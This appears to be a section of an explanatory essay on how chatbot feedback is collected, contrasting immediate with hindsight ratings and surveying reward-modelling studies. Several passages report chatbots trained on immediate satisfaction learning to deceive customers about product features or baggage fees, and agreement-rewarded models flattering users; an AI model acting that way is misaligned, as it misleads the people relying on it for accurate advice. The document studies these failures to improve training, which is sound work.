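A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user believe something false. The breezy answer does this by leading the traveller to expect to pay nothing. Misleading the user can't raise the hindsight value, because the simulator uses its own information about baggage rules. That information may be wrong, but training doesn't reward the chatbot for exploiting the user's trust.

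Liang and colleagues also worked out how long an evaluator has to wait. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the part of the outcome still unseen after *N* steps is at most γ^(*N*+1) of the largest possible total. With γ = 0.9, this limit is 31% after 10 steps and 1.3% after 40. The wait is short when the important consequences come early, as with a baggage fee, and very long for advice about a career.

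The experiment used a simulated shop to test the idea. The chatbot was given the price and eight features of each of three products, such as televisions. The customer needed one feature and had to ask about it. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, chose a product or left, and then judged which of two shops had given better service. In one version it made this judgment immediately after its decision, and in the other it was first told whether the product had the feature the customer needed.

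Utility was −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. With immediate feedback, a small chatbot reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was only 0.41 but utility was 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model ran the simulation, so a fairly poor simulator was enough here.

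### The shopping study

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with two chatbots, one trained on each kind of feedback. Participants rated their satisfaction after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the study used these returns to measure regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
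|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

An ordinary satisfaction survey would have shown no real difference between the chatbots, even though one of them left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing.

Immediate ratings also correlated with utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not detectably for the other chatbot. Whether satisfaction is a valid measure of usefulness therefore depends partly on the system people are rating. If a chatbot is honest about its products, a satisfied customer has usually found a suitable one.

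The study had 200 participants, but they used pre-written replies from only ten scenarios, so it tested ten samples of each chatbot's behaviour. The hindsight version did consistently better across them. Liang and colleagues used no human feedback to train either chatbot, but they did check their simulated customer against people. It chose the same shop as the majority in all ten scenarios they tried, though with so few scenarios the true agreement rate could still be about 70%.

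A more basic limit is that the "outcome" was a fact the shop already had on file. A rater who could look up whether the television had 8K resolution would have caught the same lies before anyone bought it. The experiment shows that feedback improves when raters learn the truth, but not whether they need to see consequences or just need access to the facts. Hindsight should matter most when the answer can't be looked up, for example when someone asks how to approach a difficult conversation with their boss, and those outcomes are also the hardest to simulate.

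Hindsight can also be incomplete. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot called a $950 model the only suitable one, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The customer would still be satisfied after buying the $950 model, because the simulation would show them that its racks were adjustable but nothing about the products they didn't buy.

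Simulators also need the right training data. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) tested a language model that predicted what would happen when a simulated robot pushed an object. The model's forecasts were accurate at first, but after training on comparisons between descriptions of outcomes, it assigned 33 to 43% of its probability to outcomes that never occur under the given conditions. Training on the outcomes themselves kept that share at or below 1.4%. This is one artificial task, but it is a good reason to check a preference-tuned model's forecasts before using them to supply hindsight.

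### Outcomes from real users

Slingshot AI, which runs a mental health chatbot called Ash, has tried to train on what its users do later. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) would ideally have used changes in depression symptoms, but found this impractical at scale because questionnaires burden users and those who keep answering are not typical. They instead used return visits, which the company logs automatically.

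A user's return days later carries little information about which sentence in a conversation helped. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict 39 signals of users' behaviour, including agreement, complaints, reported insights and returns. They used different sets of these predictions to choose the best of four replies at each turn in simulated conversations. Choosing by a mixture of 26 signals raised the estimated return rate by 1.54 percentage points, compared with 0.78 points when choosing by predicted return alone.

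Rewarding only agreement with the user raised returns by 1.47 points, almost as much as the mixture. Signs of distress also fell, but users were writing shorter messages and probably disclosing less, so the fall may not mean they were less distressed. Judged only on returns and signs of distress, agreeing with people would have seemed nearly the best policy.

The company then trained a model on the mixture and tested it against its existing one, with about 6,700 real users in each group. The return rate rose by 2.15 points after a day and 2.60 after a week. Users also expressed more positive feelings and reported more insights. These gains reflect real behaviour, but they are not improvements in mental health. Zhu and colleagues cite an association between heavier use of Ash and greater improvement. But people who feel they are improving may keep using it for that reason, and someone who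 has recovered has a good reason to stop.

The same compromise is common outside chatbots. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing site, estimates long-term value from what users do soon after seeing an image. The same action can mean different things for different users. Regular users become much more likely to save or click after looking at an image for about one second, while for other users this happens after about half a second. Developers who use quick signals in place of slow outcomes therefore have to check how well the signals predict those outcomes for each kind of user.

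### Several questions instead of one

A cheaper change is to ask current raters to score qualities such as correctness, clarity and warmth separately instead of choosing a winner. If the blunt answer about the suitcase gets 5, 5 and 1, and the breezy one gets 1, 5 and 5, both total 11. Doubling the weight on correctness puts the blunt answer ahead by 16 to 12. Separate scores show this trade-off and let the developer change it without collecting new labels.

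They don't determine what the weights should be, and they don't require raters to look up the baggage limit, so a rater who believed the breezy answer would also give it a 5 for correctness.

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether separate scores make reward models harder to exploit. Models trained only on such scores did badly because detailed labels are scarce. On RewardBench, a small model trained on HelpSteer2's separate scores got 55.8%, compared with 64.2% for one trained on 40,000 ordinary preferences. A model trained on both kinds of label at once got 71.0%.

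The researchers then used each reward model to choose among up to 405 answers or to train a language model. The joint model's choices kept improving according to a larger reward model's scores, while those of several competitors stalled or got worse. The experiment shows that separate scores help a reward model keep matching preferences when answers are optimized against it. It doesn't test usefulness, because the larger model was also trained on preference labels.

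Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, went further and replaced scores with yes-or-no questions. Raters may disagree about what counts as 3 out of 5 for conciseness, but they can more easily agree on whether an answer is concise. The NVIDIA team had a language model read the written comments behind HelpSteer3 and extract judgments such as "accuracy of information: yes". They kept only points that all of an answer's raters had made in similar words, which reduced 1.2 million judgments to about 100,000. The reward model learned to answer any such question about a text. Its score is

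log P(yes) − log P(no).

They compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers. One of the tests, RM-Bench, has an easy part, where the correct answer also has the more elaborate style, and a hard part, where the wrong answer does.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 89.2% | 64.2% | 78.5% | 68.9% |
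| Yes-or-no, always asked about accuracy | 85.3% | 79.6% | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Yes-or-no, question suited to each kind of task | 85.5% | 80.5% | 83.6% | 76.3% |

The Bradley-Terry model did better when style pointed to the right answer and much worse when style pointed to the wrong one, as expected if it had learned to reward style. The yes-or-no model depended on style far less, even when it always got the same question. On JudgeBench, which tests factual and logical correctness, most of its advantage came from the researchers choosing a suitable question for each kind of task. With the question fixed, its lead was only two points, which could be due to chance.

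A slower version of this reward model, which reasons at length before each verdict, also worked for training a language model. The language model's score on Arena Hard, where another language model judges the answers, rose from 44.0% to 55.6%, compared with 47.5% after training against the Bradley-Terry model. The gain may partly reflect the slower version's extra computation.

This remedy has the best evidence of those that leave the raters' situation unchanged. But the researchers removed every judgment about overall "helpfulness" because it was too general, and the most common words in the remaining judgments concern clarity, accuracy and relevance. The method improves the measurement of qualities that an outsider can see in a text, but it doesn't give raters the facts about the user that they lack.

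### Giving raters the missing facts

Raters can check an airline's current rules if developers give them a search engine and pay them for enough time to use it. Paying for these checks is probably the best value for money on factual questions, because the shopping study and the dispute over Wen's experiment both suggest that labels favor honest answers only when whoever produces them has access to the facts.

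Context about the user is harder to supply, and it made little difference to how well search assessors' labels predicted satisfaction. A developer could ask users, when they submit a question, what they already know and how they will use the answer. That would help with a question about a suitcase, but many people don't know which facts matter until someone asks.

Users also reveal context without being asked, in their follow-up messages. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses these messages as a training signal, with no need for raters. In its example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets something else, and complains. The method gives the model the complaint and recalculates the probability of each word in the original answer. Words that become less likely probably contributed to the problem, so training discourages them.

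This form of hindsight takes almost no extra work, but it comes only minutes after the answer. It catches ignored instructions and misunderstandings, which users notice at once. It would miss the wrong baggage limit, because the traveller thanks the chatbot and leaves before discovering the error.

Real follow-up messages are also messy. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback did come from unsatisfying answers, but training on it improved results on MT-Bench and not on a harder benchmark. Experiments with simulated users can make the method look more dependable than it is. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), 97% of the opportunities for feedback in a simulated log contained a relevant, specific, well-supported and actionable comment, while the log of real users' feedback was less usable.

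### Keeping disagreement in the score

If people want different things, better information won't make them agree, and a single score per answer still averages their preferences. One alternative is a distributional reward model, which gives each answer a range of scores. Suppose nine users out of ten value answer A at 3 and the tenth values it at −10, while everyone values answer B at 1. A has the higher average, 1.7 against 1. A developer who wants to avoid serious harm can compare the low ends of the ranges and choose B.

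Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the result about Borda counts, proposed such a model. When they trained it on Anthropic's mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels and judged answers by the low end of its predicted range, it favoured harmful answers to jailbreaks less often. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a design that aims to represent several preferences at once. On average, its scores for choosing helpful answers and for choosing harmless ones were within five points of each other, whereas some other reward models did well on one and noticeably worse on the other. This shows that the model did not neglect either quality, but not that its ranges match how much real people disagree.

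Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, tried to stop repeated training from exaggerating the majority's taste. They had GPT-4o guess which qualities, such as conciseness or vividness, had decided each recorded preference. They then assigned qualities to new prompts in the same overall proportions and instructed the model to follow them. If conciseness had decided 30% of the recorded preferences, it would guide about 30% of the new answers. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic preference test, rose by 7.66 percentage points over the starting model, 2.11 points more than with a standard method.

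This preserves variety, but a classifier selects who gets the concise answer using only the prompt, and two people who type the same question can want answers of different lengths.

A personalized reward model instead gives each person their own weights. Suppose two replies are identical except that one is a unit warmer. Someone whose weight on warmth is 1.5 would choose the warmer reply 82% of the time, and someone with a weight of −1 would choose it 27% of the time. A model that pooled them would predict 54%, which fits neither person. To estimate separate weights, a developer needs many labels from each person and a record of who gave each one.

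*UPSHIFT* (2026) tries to get this information from one user's past conversations. It assumes that when people correct a chatbot, the next answer is on average better for them than the one they corrected, which is reasonable for somebody who keeps asking for shorter answers. It then looks for a consistent direction in those corrections and steers the model's future answers that way. A simpler option is to let people choose. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it was planning several default personalities and ways for users to give feedback in real time.

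Personalization determines whose judgments a reward model learns from, but not what those people are judging. A reward model trained on the traveller's bedtime votes would score reassuring answers higher because she likes them, and a chatbot trained on those scores would reassure her more. The model would measure her satisfaction more precisely, but it could make the chatbot better at misleading her in particular. A personalized model could learn what helps her if it were trained on ratings she gave in hindsight.

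### Checking the result instead

In mathematics and programming, developers already reward models for answers that pass a check rather than for people's opinions of them. A program could likewise compare the baggage limit in an answer with the airline's published table. A warm tone wouldn't affect the result, and the check would be easy to repeat.

Checks have their own errors. Wang and colleagues point out that a program may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" when the answer key has "3 hours". More seriously, a check measures only what somebody has decided to count as success.

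*PersonaChatBench* (2026) scored 19 models in conversations with simulated users, first on whether the conversation ended in a suitable recorded choice and second on how well the assistant met the user's needs. Models that scored higher on choices tended to score lower on needs. Much of this was due to a single need, which a simulated traveller voiced in 93% of the conversations where it applied. Meeting it often meant delaying the choice that the first score required, so assistants lost points for leaving the decision open, not for choosing badly. With only 19 models, the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is clear enough that rewarding completed bookings encourages an assistant to hurry someone who wants to think it over.

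Confirming that an answer is correct also doesn't show that it helped anybody. A particular student may be unable to follow a correct proof, and an accurate list of baggage rules may be too long to read late at night.

### Cost, privacy and luck

Labels that measure outcomes are expensive to collect. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) ranks methods for evaluating personal advice from cheapest to most expensive. The cheapest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as offering support without endorsing a doubtful belief. Using models to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out costs more. Comparing whole conversations by how much people later regret them costs the most, because someone has to follow up with the users.

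Follow-ups are also intrusive. To find out whether advice about a marriage helped, a company would have to ask about the marriage weeks later. Anderson and colleagues accept this objection and call for follow-ups that are optional and collect as little information as possible. They reply that companies already affect people's lives by optimizing for engagement, and nobody checks how. That is a fair point about current practice, but it doesn't solve the problem that people who agree to a follow-up may differ from those who don't.

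Outcomes also depend on luck and on the user. If the clerk lets the heavy suitcase through, the traveller will give the breezy answer a good hindsight rating that it didn't deserve. This kind of luck makes ratings less reliable. If a developer randomly assigns users to answers, both groups will include lucky and unlucky people, and careful and careless ones, so their effects average out. The developer also doesn't need to know how people would have managed alone, because comparing two answers requires only the difference between their outcomes.

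Measuring outcomes takes many users. If one answer leads to success 60% of the time and another 70% of the time, a developer needs about 350 people per answer to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A rater can compare the same two answers in a few minutes. Nobody could collect outcomes for every pair in a preference dataset, so the most practical way to use them is to check labels that are quicker to collect. A company could follow up a few thousand randomly assigned conversations and see which quick judgments had predicted the results. Cooper proposed the same kind of check for search engines in 1973.

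### Comfort and enjoyment

The strongest objection is that measurable success is sometimes the wrong goal. People may want comfort, like the panicking speaker, or a laugh, like someone who asks for a silly poem. A developer that overrode these wishes would be imposing its own idea of what is good for people. Anderson and colleagues agree that training for well-being risks paternalism. They propose a separate mode that users can choose and overrule, and they consider immediate preference a reasonable target for tasks such as summarizing and coding.

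Comfort fits the definition of usefulness if the person wanted comfort. The speaker who calms down after reading a kind reply got what she came for, and she can report that accurately at once. The traveller was also comforted, but only because she believed something false about her suitcase. The two cases differ in whether the person would still be glad of the answer once they knew the facts.

Hindsight ratings come close to measuring usefulness. They let people decide for themselves what mattered, which a check of task success does not, so a speaker can still prefer a warm reply after her talk, even if the talk went badly. They are also collected later than a thumbs-up, so a traveller rates the advice after seeing the bill.
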